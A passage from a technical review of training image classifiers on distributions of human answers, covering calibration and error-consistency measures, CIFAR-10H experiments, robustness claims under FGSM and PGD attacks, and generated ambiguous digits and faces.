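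*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) uses this distance under the name DistCE and calls it a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. This is correct if the target is the full response distribution, but not if the target comes from a few answers. Suppose 90% of people would say cat and the rest dog. If six people are asked, all six will say cat 53% of the time, so a model gets the lowest expected distance by giving cat a probability of 1 rather than 0.9. With few answers per item, DistCE can therefore reward overconfidence.

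### Equal entropy is not a match

Because entropy ignores which classes share the probability, it is also 0.61 for a model that splits 70/30 between cat and truck where people split between cat and dog. The table shows a network with nearly this fault. (It keeps 0.01 for dog, because with zero its NLL would be infinite.)

| | People | Overconfident network | Network that sees a truck |
|---|---|---|---|
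| Cat | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Deer | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Entropy | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Human-choice NLL | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

By entropy, the network that sees a truck is almost perfect. But it predicts people's answers much worse than the overconfident network does.

Many papers report a rank correlation between model and human entropy. Researchers rank the items by how much people disagreed and by the model's entropy, then correlate the two rankings. A high value means that the model is most uncertain on the items that divide people most. It does not measure whether the model and people are torn between the same classes, or whether their amounts of uncertainty match. For example, a model whose entropy is half the human value on every photograph has a perfect rank correlation.

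Small samples also distort the ranking of photographs by ambiguity, especially when the photographs have different numbers of answers. If two photographs both have a true 50/50 split, one with six answers will have an entropy of 0.60 on average and one with 50 answers will have 0.68, so the photograph with more answers tends to rank as more ambiguous.

### How often people err, and how

If the true class is known, the cross-entropy separates exactly into a part for how often people are wrong and a part for which wrong answers they give. Hou (2026), in *HumanDec*, uses this split to study classifiers fine-tuned on human choices. Let $a$ be the share of people who choose the true class and $b$ the model's probability for it. Let $\tilde h$ and $\tilde p$ be the human and model distributions over the wrong classes only, rescaled so that each adds up to one. A wrong class *k* then has a human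 share of $(1-a)\tilde h_k$ and a model probability of $(1-b)\tilde p_k$. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

$$CE = \underbrace{-a\log b-(1-a)\log(1-b)}_{CE_{Bern}(a,\,b)} + (1-a)\,CE(\tilde h,\tilde p)$$

For the overconfident network, $a$ is 0.7 and $b$ is 0.95, which makes the correctness term 0.93. Everyone who was wrong said dog, while the network gives dog 0.8 of its wrong-class probability and deer the rest. The error-content term is therefore 0.3 × (−log 0.8), or 0.07, and the total is 1.00. A perfect match would have a correctness term of 0.61 and an error-content term of 0, so the network could reduce the first by 0.32 but the second by only 0.07, which makes overconfidence its main fault.

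The network that predicts a truck has the opposite fault. Its terms are 0.61 and 1.02, so it predicts perfectly how often people are wrong but very badly which wrong answers they give.

On easy items, the factor $(1-a)$ gives little weight to which mistakes people make. If only 2% of people misread a photograph, a model can predict their wrong answers badly with little increase in its NLL. The average NLL on a dataset of mostly easy items therefore mainly reflects the correctness term. As a result, overall NLL and agreement on specific mistakes can favor different models, as they did when Hou tested classifiers on a second experiment.

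### Second choices

Second-best accuracy, the share of photographs on which the model's second choice matches people's second choice, is a simpler check on which categories a model confuses. Peterson and colleagues introduced it because top-choice accuracy was close to its maximum. Top-choice accuracy also can't distinguish a network that nearly classified a dog as a cat from one that nearly classified it as a truck.

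The overconfident network passes this test on the blurred cat, although it gives dog only 0.04 where people give it 0.30. On a photograph that everyone calls a cat, people have no second choice to match. If 49 out of 50 people say cat, the second choice depends on one person, who may have made a mistake.

Baan and colleagues propose a stricter version, RankCS, which requires the whole order of classes to match. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on the sentence-pair task that Lalor and colleagues used. Its top choice matched the majority on 74% of sentence pairs, but its full ranking of the three classes matched on only 62%.

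### Getting the same items wrong

A model and a person who are both right 80% of the time may fail on completely different items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to measure how far their failures coincide. It is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, applied to whether each answer was right or wrong:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

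Here $c_{obs}$ is the share of items that the model and the person both get right or both get wrong, and $c_{exp}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent, given their accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$. Suppose each misses 20 items out of 100, and 12 of these are the same. Then both are right on 72 items and both are wrong on 12, so $c_{obs}$ is 0.84. Since $c_{exp}$ is 0.68, kappa is 0.5.

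Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two classifiers are equally accurate, kappa is the proportion of responses that one would have to copy from the other, with the rest independent. Here the model behaves as if it copied half of the person's results.

Unequal accuracies limit how high kappa can go, so a model can look less human simply because it is more accurate. If a person is right on 75% of items and a model on 95%, kappa can't exceed 0.27, even if the person also misses every item that the model misses. If only one is always right, kappa is zero, and if both are always right, kappa is undefined.

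A classifier can match the distribution of people's responses perfectly, yet its top answers may share none of their mistakes. Suppose people split 70/30 on every photograph and the majority is always right. A classifier that reproduces this split and answers with its top class never makes a mistake, so its error consistency with every person is zero.

Measuring error consistency also takes a lot of data. Klein and colleagues found in simulations that with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines reported in earlier work. They reanalysed a well-known comparison of 52 networks with human observers on distorted photographs. People still agreed with one another more than the networks agreed with people, but the data weren't enough to distinguish networks with neighbouring ranks. They recommend at least 1,000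 trials per classifier and an accuracy of around 75%.

### Making the same mistake

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores the model's probabilities. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a version of kappa that corrects both faults. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, give the example of one system that calls bears cats and another that calls them books. Their measure, misclassification agreement, applies kappa to the specific wrong classes, using only the items that both parties get wrong.

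The correction for chance matters here because a person and a model may favor the same wrong answer. Suppose both misclassify 12 photographs, choosing from 16 classes, and give the same wrong answer on six. That agreement would be well above chance if their wrong answers were spread evenly across the classes. But if each says "dog" on two thirds of these photographs, they would agree about 45% of the time by chance, and kappa is only about 0.1. Some papers, including Hou's, report the uncorrected percentage.

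When only shared errors count, each model is scored on a different set of trials. A more accurate model shares fewer errors with people, and those are probably on harder items. On clear images there may be almost no shared errors. Hou also uses a variant that keeps every trial on which the person was wrong and checks whether the model's top choice is the person's answer. This scores every model on the same trials, but counts a correct answer as a failure to match.

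A model can be close to human levels on one kind of error agreement but not on the other. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grouped distorted photographs by how much the distortion reduced human accuracy. On moderately difficult photographs, several models came close to human levels of misclassification agreement, but their error consistency with people was lower than that between people. When the distortion was so strong that people were guessing, they no longer agreed with one another. A model's agreement with individuals therefore needs to be compared with how well people agree with one another on the same items.

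Researchers who don't have people's and classifiers' answers to the same photographs can still compare tables of which classes each group mistakes for which. Summarising such a table in one number can hide differences between the groups. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) examined one-way confusions, as when a classifier calls many cats dogs but few dogs cats. People showed some imbalance in 71% of class pairs and networks in 54%, but where there was an imbalance, it was over three times as large in the networks. Some networks trained on distorted images had about the same overall imbalance as people, but it was spread over fewer pairs.

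### Calibration when people disagree

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort items into bins by the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its top class, and take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of items in each bin. Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer for each item, which in many datasets is the majority vote.

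Baan and colleagues argue that ECE is then misleading wherever people disagree. A classifier that outputs the exact response distribution always agrees with the majority but is never fully confident on a disputed item, and ECE counts the gap between its accuracy and its confidence as an error. For the 100 photographs with 14-to-6 splits in the first section, its accuracy would be 1, its confidence 0.70, and its ECE 0.30.

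They showed this on about 1,500 sentence pairs with 100 answers each. They also tried temperature scaling, which makes a model less confident by dividing all its scores by the same number.

| | ECE | Average DistCE |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa with temperature scaling | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Response distribution itself | 0.25 | 0 |

The human response distribution has the worst ECE of the three. Temperature scaling removes most of RoBERTa's ECE but brings its predictions only slightly closer to people's answers. On average, the model went from less uncertain than people to more uncertain, and it matched them almost perfectly on fewer items. The comparison is a little unfair to temperature scaling, because Baan and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE, and one chosen to fit human answers might have done better. The sentence pairs were also ones on which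 earlier annotators had disagreed, which raises the response distribution's ECE. In a dataset where 95% of people give the majority answer, a model that matched people perfectly would have an ECE of only 0.05.

The argument depends on what counts as the correct answer. In *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, Leznik (2026) simulated a model that knew the true probability for every item and scored it using the more probable class as each item's label. ECE was 0.1151 with both 500 and 10,000 items. But if each label is a random draw from the true probabilities, ECE approaches zero as the data grow, as Leznik notes. Scoring a classifier against one randomly chosen human answer per item would therefore remove the bias that Baan and colleagues identified.

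Leznik nevertheless concludes that ECE is the wrong measure whenever labels are probabilities, partly on the grounds that it would score a model that gives 0.99 better than one that gives the true probability of 0.51. This reason is mistaken, because ECE averages the outcomes in a bin before comparing them with the model's confidence. With many such items, the model that gives 0.51 would have an ECE near zero, and the model that gives 0.99 would have an ECE of about 0.48.

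ECE is still not a good test of a match with people when it is computed against random human answers. Suppose 90% of people say "cat" for half the photographs and 50% say it for the other half, and a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 for all of them. The model's ECE is close to zero because the errors cancel within the bin, but its probability is off by 0.2 on every photograph. Leznik's alternative has the same weakness, because it compares the average confidence in each bin with the average human probability. DistCE and NLL compare the distributions item by item, so they reveal the mismatch.

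If the correct answer comes from outside the group of respondents, for instance because the photographer knows the animal was a cat, expected calibration error (ECE) is a valid measure of whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that reproduces human doubt may then correctly receive a bad score, because its confidence does not match its accuracy.

### Predicting people and being right

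In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) argue that one distribution can't express both the model's chance of being right and the variation in human answers. If a model gives every class the same probability, that could mean either that people find all the answers plausible or that the model can't predict which answer is right. They would use the distribution to represent the variation in human answers and use something else to predict the model's errors.

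The difference is greatest where most people are wrong. If five out of six people call a badly distorted bear a dog, a model that matches them perfectly assigns a probability of 0.83 to dog and 0.17 to bear. Its human-choice NLL is 0.45, the lowest possible, but its top answer is wrong, and its loss against the correct label is 1.79.

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of photographs with added noise that at most one of six people classified correctly, while at least four of five neural networks did. It also includes photographs that all six people classified correctly, while at most one network did.

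A classifier that perfectly reproduces the distribution of human responses can be more accurate than a typical person where most people are right. On the blurred cat, a randomly chosen person is right 70% of the time, but a classifier that reproduces the 70/30 split and answers with its top class is right every time. It effectively takes a majority vote, so it avoids mistakes that only some people make but repeats those that most people share.

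### Does a human-like model make a worse teammate?

Steyvers and colleagues studied when a person and a machine together do better than two people or two machines. They collected 28,997 classifications of noisy photographs from 145 people, each with a confidence rating of low, medium or high, and predictions from five types of network. They used a statistical model to combine the answers and confidence of pairs of classifiers, human or machine, and to estimate the correlation between their underlying scores. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

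A lower correlation is useful because a partner who makes different mistakes provides more new information. In their model, each classifier gives the true class a score that is higher on average by $a$, with random variation of standard deviation $\sigma$. For two classifiers that are equally good and have a correlation of $\rho$, the accuracy of the pair depends on

$$r = \frac{a}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

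A single classifier has $r = a/\sigma$, as does a pair with a correlation of 1. With two classes and partners who are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives the pair an accuracy of 84% at a correlation of 0.4 and 82% at 0.7. If the partner copies the person exactly, the pair's accuracy stays at 80%.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be as independent of human judgement as possible, which they note conflicts with building models that imitate people. However, if one partner is much better than the other, a higher correlation between their judgements can improve the pair's performance. They didn't train any network on human answers, so their experiment doesn't show how much such training would raise the correlation.

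A model trained on pooled answers roughly summarizes what 50 other people would say, so it can also differ from the person using it. If one of the six people who saw a dog in the blurred photograph consults it, it gives cat a probability of 0.7 and can correct them. With the distorted bear, it would mislead the one person who was right. Fine-tuning on group responses should therefore still help with a person's individual mistakes, but it can't help with shared ones, which a more independent model might catch.

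The benefit of independence is also limited in practice, because someone has to decide whether to believe the person or the model. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), correctness correlated at 0.41 between people and a model and at 0.60 between two models. Always choosing the correct answer when either the person or the model gave it would have raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points over either alone. The rules tested for choosing between their answers were only slightly more accurate than the better of the two.

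People may also ignore a model that often contradicts them. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) assume that people keep their own answer when they feel sure and sometimes follow the AI when they don't. They also assume that the more often the AI contradicts answers people feel sure about, the less people follow it when they are unsure. If it contradicts 20% of the confident answers, people take its advice in 80% of the uncertain cases. Under these assumptions, a model that imitates people where they are confident makes them more willing to accept its help where they aren't.

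Amin and colleagues train one model to agree with people and another to be right where people are unsure, and switch between them. On a benchmark built from recorded human accuracy and confidence, team accuracy rose by up to 9% compared with an ordinary model. This gain depends heavily on the assumed rule for trust. The model that agrees with people also reinforces people's confident mistakes.

### Doubt as a reason to defer

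Supporters of human-like classifiers can reply that the main benefit is the uncertainty these classifiers express. A classifier that gives the blurred cat 0.7 instead of 0.95 can flag the photograph and pass it on instead of acting on it. In the data of Steyvers and colleagues, confidence was useful for deciding between two answers. On the noisiest photographs, combining a person's and a network's choices alone gave an accuracy of 63.6%, and adding the confidence of both raised it to 72.2%.

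But the benefit of deferring depends on who receives the photograph. A classifier that reproduces human uncertainty defers on the photographs that people find hard. If the blurred cat goes to one random person, that person has a 70% chance of being right, although the classifier's top choice was already correct. Deferring makes more sense if the photograph goes to a specialist or to several people, or if someone can take a sharper picture. Deciding when an ordinary person should take over requires knowing where the model is likely to be wrong and the person right, and the response distribution doesn't contain that information.

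Human-like doubt can also be lower on images a classifier gets wrong than on images it gets right. The answers for the distorted bear, five for dog and one for bear, have an entropy of 0.45, compared with 0.61 for the blurred cat. A system that defers when entropy is above 0.5 would defer on the cat, which it had right, and label the bear a dog. Asking people how sure they are may help with this. In the examples Steyvers and colleagues show of photographs that most people misread, all six participants had reported low confidence, information that is missing when a classifier is trained only on their choices.

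## Training on pooled responses to images

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. To make CIFAR-10H, Peterson and colleagues collected human answers for the 10,000 test photographs, so that researchers could compare people with networks that had learned from the training photographs. The low resolution helped, because people make so few mistakes on sharp photographs that 50 answers per photograph would rarely show any disagreement.

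Peterson and colleagues recruited 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person classified 200 photographs, 20 from each class, by clicking one of ten labels around the picture. The order of the labels varied, so a habit of clicking in one place wouldn't favor one class. After every 20 photographs, participants saw an obvious one as an attention check, and the researchers removed the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. This left 511,400 answers, between 47 and 63 per photograph. The researchers paid participants $1.50 each, less than $4,000 in total.

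Most of the disagreement is in about 30% of the photographs. For the rest, the response distribution is close to a hard label. The public version of the dataset in the TensorFlow catalogue includes the averages and the individual answers, with an identifier for each annotator.

### Training from scratch

Peterson and colleagues first trained eight types of convolutional network, a standard design for images that applies the same small filters across the whole picture. They trained each type from scratch ten times, each time on a different 9,000 of the 10,000 photographs. They did this once with the official hard labels and once with the response distributions. One test set was the 50,000 photographs normally used for training, which these networks had not seen. The other test sets were progressively less like CIFAR-10. The most distant, ImageNet-Far, contains shrunken photographs of things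 that fit the ten classes only loosely, such as gazelles for "deer" and zebras for "horse".

| | Hard labels | Response distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy, ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% |
| Cross-entropy, CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Cross-entropy, ImageNet-Far | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The table gives averages over the eight types of network, and both measures compare the networks with the official labels. Every type was more accurate on every test set after training on response distributions, though the gains were small. Peterson and colleagues emphasise that the benefit, which they measure in percentage points, grows as the test photographs become less familiar. The proportional reduction in errors, however, was smaller on ImageNet-Far (4%) than on CIFAR-10 (6%).

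Cross-entropy changed much more. A network that gave all ten classes a probability of 0.1 on every photograph would have a cross-entropy of 2.30. On ImageNet-Far, the networks trained on hard labels had a higher cross-entropy than this, although their top choice was right about half the time, because they were nearly certain of many of their wrong answers. On held-out CIFAR-10H photographs, the networks trained on response distributions were far less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. Their second choice also matched people's second choice about 5% more often.

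The 84.5% accuracy is low for CIFAR-10 because the training set had only 9,000 photographs. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), two networks pretrained on a large collection of other photographs reached 97.3% and 98.1% on the CIFAR-10H photographs. They made so few errors that training on human answers could improve their accuracy only slightly.

Peterson and colleagues' second experiment fits this. They trained the eight types of network on the usual 50,000 photographs, then fine-tuned them on 9,000 of the others with either hard labels or response distributions. They report that the human labels neither raised nor lowered accuracy. Average human-choice NLL on held-out photographs was 0.53 after fine-tuning on hard labels and 0.31 after fine-tuning on response distributions. Cross-entropy against the official labels was slightly worse with response distributions,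 at 0.16 compared with 0.14. Less confident predictions slightly worsen cross-entropy for a network that is nearly always right, whereas the networks trained from scratch made enough errors to benefit from them.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh repeated the from-scratch comparison in 2026 with one type of network, training on 8,000 photographs and testing on the other 2,000, ten times. Training on response distributions rather than hard labels gave an accuracy of 86.9% versus 85.7%, a human-choice NLL of 0.51 versus 0.73, and a correlation between the network's entropy and people's of 0.39 versus 0.29. The hard labels were majority votes from the same answers, so both kinds of label had the same most probable class for each photograph, and corrections to the official labels can't explain the difference. The gap in accuracy is about one standard deviation between repeats, while the gap in NLL is more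 than five.

### The claim of resistance to attack

Peterson and colleagues also claim that training on human answers makes networks more resistant to adversarial attacks. Such an attack changes the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person hardly notices, but in a way calculated to make the network misclassify it. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the weights, whereas FGSM uses the gradient with respect to the pixels and changes every pixel *x* in the direction that increases the loss:

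$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. Peterson and colleagues set it to 4 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, and attacked the fine-tuned networks from their second experiment:

| Type of network | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, response distributions | Difference (points) | Loss, hard labels | Loss, response distributions |
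|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet preact | 17% | 29% | +12 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Wide ResNet | 24% | 35% | +11 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| ResNet | 15% | 23% | +8 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| DenseNet | 17% | 19% | +2 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| VGG | 7% | 8% | +1 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Shake-Shake | 39% | 39% | 0 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| ResNext | 25% | 24% | −1 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| PyramidNet | 22% | 19% | −3 | 5.7 | 2.8 |

The loss is about half as large for the networks fine-tuned on response distributions. Their accuracy is 1 to 12 points higher for five of the eight types, lower for two and the same for one.

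Peterson and colleagues then used a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and keeps the total change within the same limit. It reduced accuracy to 0% for networks trained on hard labels and 1% for those trained on response distributions. In the second group, the loss rose more slowly and soon levelled off. The researchers conclude that networks which behave more like people take much more effort to attack successfully.

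An attack succeeds once any wrong class overtakes the right one, and a further rise in the loss only reflects more confidence in the wrong answer. If an attack on a photograph of a cat pushes the dog score 8 above the cat score, the loss with two classes is log(1 + *e*⁸), or about 8. Dividing all the network's scores by two reduces the gap to 4 and the loss to about 4, but the top class stays the same for every photograph, with or without an attack. The rescaled network is exactly as easy to fool as the original, and FGSM would change the pixels in the same way. Lower confidence alone can therefore halve the loss, and training on response distributions does lower confidence.

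Lower confidence alone can't explain why some networks also classified more attacked photographs correctly. One possible explanation is gradient masking, in which harmful changes exist but the attack fails because the gradient is a poor guide to them. Label smoothing, which gives every wrong class the same small probability and uses no human answers, can apparently cause it. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported that label smoothing made networks more accurate under FGSM and several other attacks. According to *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020), however, this protection fails when the attacker takes larger steps or restarts from different points, and is not real robustness. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) also attributes inflated results to gradient masking from label smoothing. None of these papers tested human answers, but response distributions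 also soften the targets, and Peterson and colleagues' FGSM test can't rule out gradient masking.

High accuracy under FGSM was already weak evidence of resistance to attack in 2017. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), two networks trained on photographs altered by FGSM classified 91% and 95% of such photographs correctly, but none of those altered by seven steps of PGD. Defences that train on more strongly attacked photographs do much better. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) lists four with accuracies of 49% to 54% under PGD, compared with 0% for an ordinary network that scored 18.6% under FGSM. The best network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reached 74% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*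 (2026) still lists it first for CIFAR-10. The attack settings are not identical across these papers, but an accuracy of 1% shows almost no resistance.

Nobody seems to have repeated the test in 2025 or 2026 with stronger attacks on networks trained with human answers. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh didn't test any attacks. Collins and colleagues measured only the loss after FGSM, so the lower loss they found with stated probabilities may also reflect lower confidence.

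Reznik, Sipper and Lapid (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied the reverse question of whether networks that resist attacks classify images as people do. They generated 1,008 images on which pairs of attack-resistant classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked people what each image showed. Each of the four classifiers was tested on images made with pairs that excluded it. All four predicted people's answers better than chance, but less well than the majority answer of other participants did. The same was true of 17 further resistant models. Reznik and colleagues recommend testing resistance to attacks and similarity to people separately.

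### Making digits that divide people

People may also disagree about images on which two classifiers disagree. Wei and colleagues used this idea to produce many ambiguous handwritten digits in the style of MNIST, which they called variMNIST. Peterson and colleagues, by contrast, were limited to the disagreement that existing photographs happened to cause.

They generated the digits with a diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise from images. To make a new image, a program starts from random noise and has the model remove a little of it at a time, here in 50 steps, until something like a handwritten digit remains. Wei and colleagues added a small correction to each step:

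$$x_{t-1} = D(x_t) - \gamma \nabla_{x_t}\, \ell(x_t)$$

$D$ is the ordinary denoising step, $\ell$ is a loss calculated from the output of one or two classifiers, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. The formula resembles an adversarial attack, except that the diffusion model keeps moving the image back towards something that looks handwritten. Images made from classifiers' gradients alone tend to look like noise, and people classify them almost at random.

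They used two kinds of loss. For an image between 3 and 5, "uncertainty guidance" uses one classifier and a target of 0.5 for each digit. "Controversial guidance" uses two classifiers with opposite targets, 3 for the first and 5 for the second, and adds up their cross-entropies:

$$\ell = H(q_1, p_1) + H(q_2, p_2)$$

To keep out scribbles, Wei and colleagues first ran a separate experiment in which people said whether generated images were digits. They trained a small network to predict the share of people who said yes, and its predictions correlated at 0.80 with the human shares. They then used the network to help steer image generation and to discard images that scored below 0.5. They also kept uncertainty images only if the classifier gave both digits a probability above 0.4, and controversial images only if each classifier gave its own digit a probability above 0.9.

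Wei and colleagues used five classifiers already trained on MNIST: a vision transformer (ViT), a small VGG network, CORnet (a network modelled loosely on the brain's visual system), a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a logistic regression. They made 2,000 uncertainty images with each classifier and 1,000 controversial images with each of the ten pairs of classifiers, for a total of 20,000 images.

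Participants saw one image at a time and chose a digit from 0 to 9 with no time limit. After exclusions, 246 people had given 116,715 answers to 19,943 images. For nearly 80% of the images, at least four fifths of the answers went to one or both of the two intended digits. People also took longer over images that caused more disagreement (the correlation between response time and entropy was 0.55), which suggests that they were hesitating and not just making slips. Some pairs of digits were much easier to blend than others. Images between 4 and 9 or between 1 and 7 divided people as intended more than 35% of the time, while images between 7 and 8 did so less than 3% of the time.

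However, the criterion for dividing people was lenient. Each of the two digits had to receive at least 10% of the answers, and with about six answers per image, one person choosing a digit was enough to meet that threshold. For about half of the images, the entropy of people's answers was close to zero. Some of these images probably divide people too, but too rarely to show up in six answers. Others are presumably ambiguous only for classifiers.

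### What changed after fine-tuning

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned each classifier on an equal mix of MNIST and variMNIST and kept 20% of the data for testing. The fine-tuned classifiers predicted people's answers about 20 percentage points more often than the originals. They improved both on images that people disagreed about little and on images that people disagreed about a lot. The rank correlation between VGG's entropy and people's rose from 0.08 to 0.74.

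Of the five classifiers, ViT and the MLP improved most at predicting people's responses, and the logistic regression improved least. Accuracy on MNIST itself rose slightly for ViT and VGG, stayed the same for CORnet and the MLP, and fell for the logistic regression. A likely reason is that it calculates each digit's score as a weighted sum of the pixels, with no layers in between. It can't learn a new feature that appears only in ambiguous digits, so weights that fit those digits better may fit clear ones worse.

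Wei and colleagues chose images in a way that makes the improvement look larger than it would on other ambiguous digits. On a controversial image, two classifiers are each more than 90% sure of a different digit. A person's answer can match at most one of them, so their average accuracy in predicting people's answers is at most 50%. On an uncertainty image, the classifier is split almost evenly between two digits. Each classifier helped to make about 30% of the images, and its score on those images was bound to be poor before fine-tuning.

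The starting correlation of 0.08 has a similar problem. Wei and colleagues had selected the images so that VGG's entropy was high on the uncertainty images made with it and low on its controversial images, regardless of how people answered. This doesn't affect the final value of 0.74, which is high given how noisy an entropy calculated from six answers is.

Wei and colleagues don't specify whether they trained on response distributions or single answers. They name only the loss function, cross-entropy, which works with both. (For the network that judged whether an image was a digit, they do say the target was the share of people who said yes.) Both kinds of target give the same expected gradient if images with more answers get more weight, so in theory the choice makes little difference. But it may matter slightly when each image has few answers. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept only five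 answers per CIFAR-10H photograph, the negative log-likelihood of human choices (lower is better) was 0.586 for networks trained on the resulting distributions and 0.565 for networks trained on the same answers one at a time.

The paper also doesn't say whether the 80:20 split was by image or by answer, which is a more serious omission. If it was by answer, most test images would also have appeared in training with other people's answers, and a network could do well by remembering those answers. Wei and colleagues have published their code and data, so other researchers can check both points.

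The results also leave part of the response distribution untested. A network could match people's top choice and entropy but split its probability between 5 and 8 when people choose only between 3 and 5. Human-choice NLL would have revealed this mismatch, but Wei and colleagues don't report it.

### Natural images and faces

Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with generated pictures in nine broad classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Here they used CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. They guided one diffusion model to produce CLIP's numerical summary of an image at a point where classifiers disagreed, and a second diffusion model turned this summary into a picture. People disagreed most often about pictures between bird and monkey, crab and insect, or frog and turtle.

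Group-level fine-tuning improved the prediction of people's answers by about 4 points, a fifth of the gain on digits. Wei and colleagues consider the results consistent with those for digits, and fine-tuning did improve prediction in both cases. The gain may be smaller because they trained differently here, adjusting only a final layer, which can't separate pictures that CLIP doesn't distinguish. But CLIP's answers may also have been closer to people's from the start, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

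Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, applied the method to facial expressions. They used a classifier trained on RAF-DB, a standard set of face photographs, to generate faces between two of six emotions (surprise, fear, disgust, happiness, sadness and anger). They kept a face only if the classifier's output for each intended emotion was higher than for three quarters of the RAF-DB photographs. The 66 of 100 participants who passed the attention checks gave 22,450 answers to 1,678 faces, or about 13 per face, twice as many per image as in the digit experiment.

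They fine-tuned three classifiers on two parts generated faces to one part RAF-DB. Prediction of people's answers improved by 5 points for CLIP, 14 for a network called DAN and 35 for one called ResEmoNet. For DAN, the correlation between its entropy and people's rose from 0.26 to 0.85. Accuracy on RAF-DB stayed about the same. As with the natural images, CLIP itself did not change, only the small network on top of it. The size of a gain also depends on how badly a classifier predicted people beforehand, so ResEmoNet needn't be the best of the three afterwards. (In all three experiments, further training on a single participant's answers added up to about 5 points more.)

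The design of the task may have caused some of the disagreement about faces. Each face appeared for only 200 milliseconds, and participants then had to choose one of the six emotions, even if they had seen no clear emotion or needed a second look. A classifier has no such time limit on its input, but fine-tuning trains it to reproduce the responses people gave after a brief look. Those responses are the right target for predicting reactions to a glimpse, but people might have agreed more if they had had more time.

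### When every test image is meant to be ambiguous

Wei and Deng and their colleagues took their new training and test images from the same generator and applied the same filters to both. This is a reasonable way to study disagreement, because on a set of mostly clear images nearly everyone agrees, and one person's slip can determine which image ranks as more ambiguous. That may partly explain why Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's entropy correlation on ordinary CIFAR-10H photographs was only 0.39. The difference between 0.39 and 0.85 does not show that a network can learn people's doubts about faces better than their doubts about animals and vehicles.

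We can't expect the same gains on ordinary images either, because few of them are ambiguous. If one digit in 20 is ambiguous, and fine-tuning improves predictions of people's answers by 20 points on ambiguous digits but not at all on clear ones, the average improvement is one point.

The networks may also have learned to recognise generated images. In the training data, real MNIST digits always had one certain answer, while the answers for generated digits often showed disagreement. A network that could tell the two kinds apart, perhaps by slight differences in the strokes, could make confident predictions for real digits and uncertain ones for generated digits. It would stay accurate on MNIST but be overconfident about a real 4 written so carelessly that it could pass for a 9. This can't be the whole explanation for the digit results, because a correlation of 0.74 also requires the network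 to predict which generated images people disagree about most. Researchers could measure how much it contributes by asking people about difficult real digits and comparing their answers with the network's.

Generated images also have no correct answer. For an image made to lie between a 3 and a 5, researchers can measure how well a classifier predicts people's answers but not whether those answers are right. Peterson and colleagues could measure both on CIFAR-10H, because its photographs show real animals and vehicles. Their more distant test sets had official labels but no human answers. Their networks remained more accurate on those sets' photographs of gazelles and zebras, but the experiment couldn't test whether the networks still matched people's uncertainty about them.

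## What human uncertainty adds beyond corrected and softened labels

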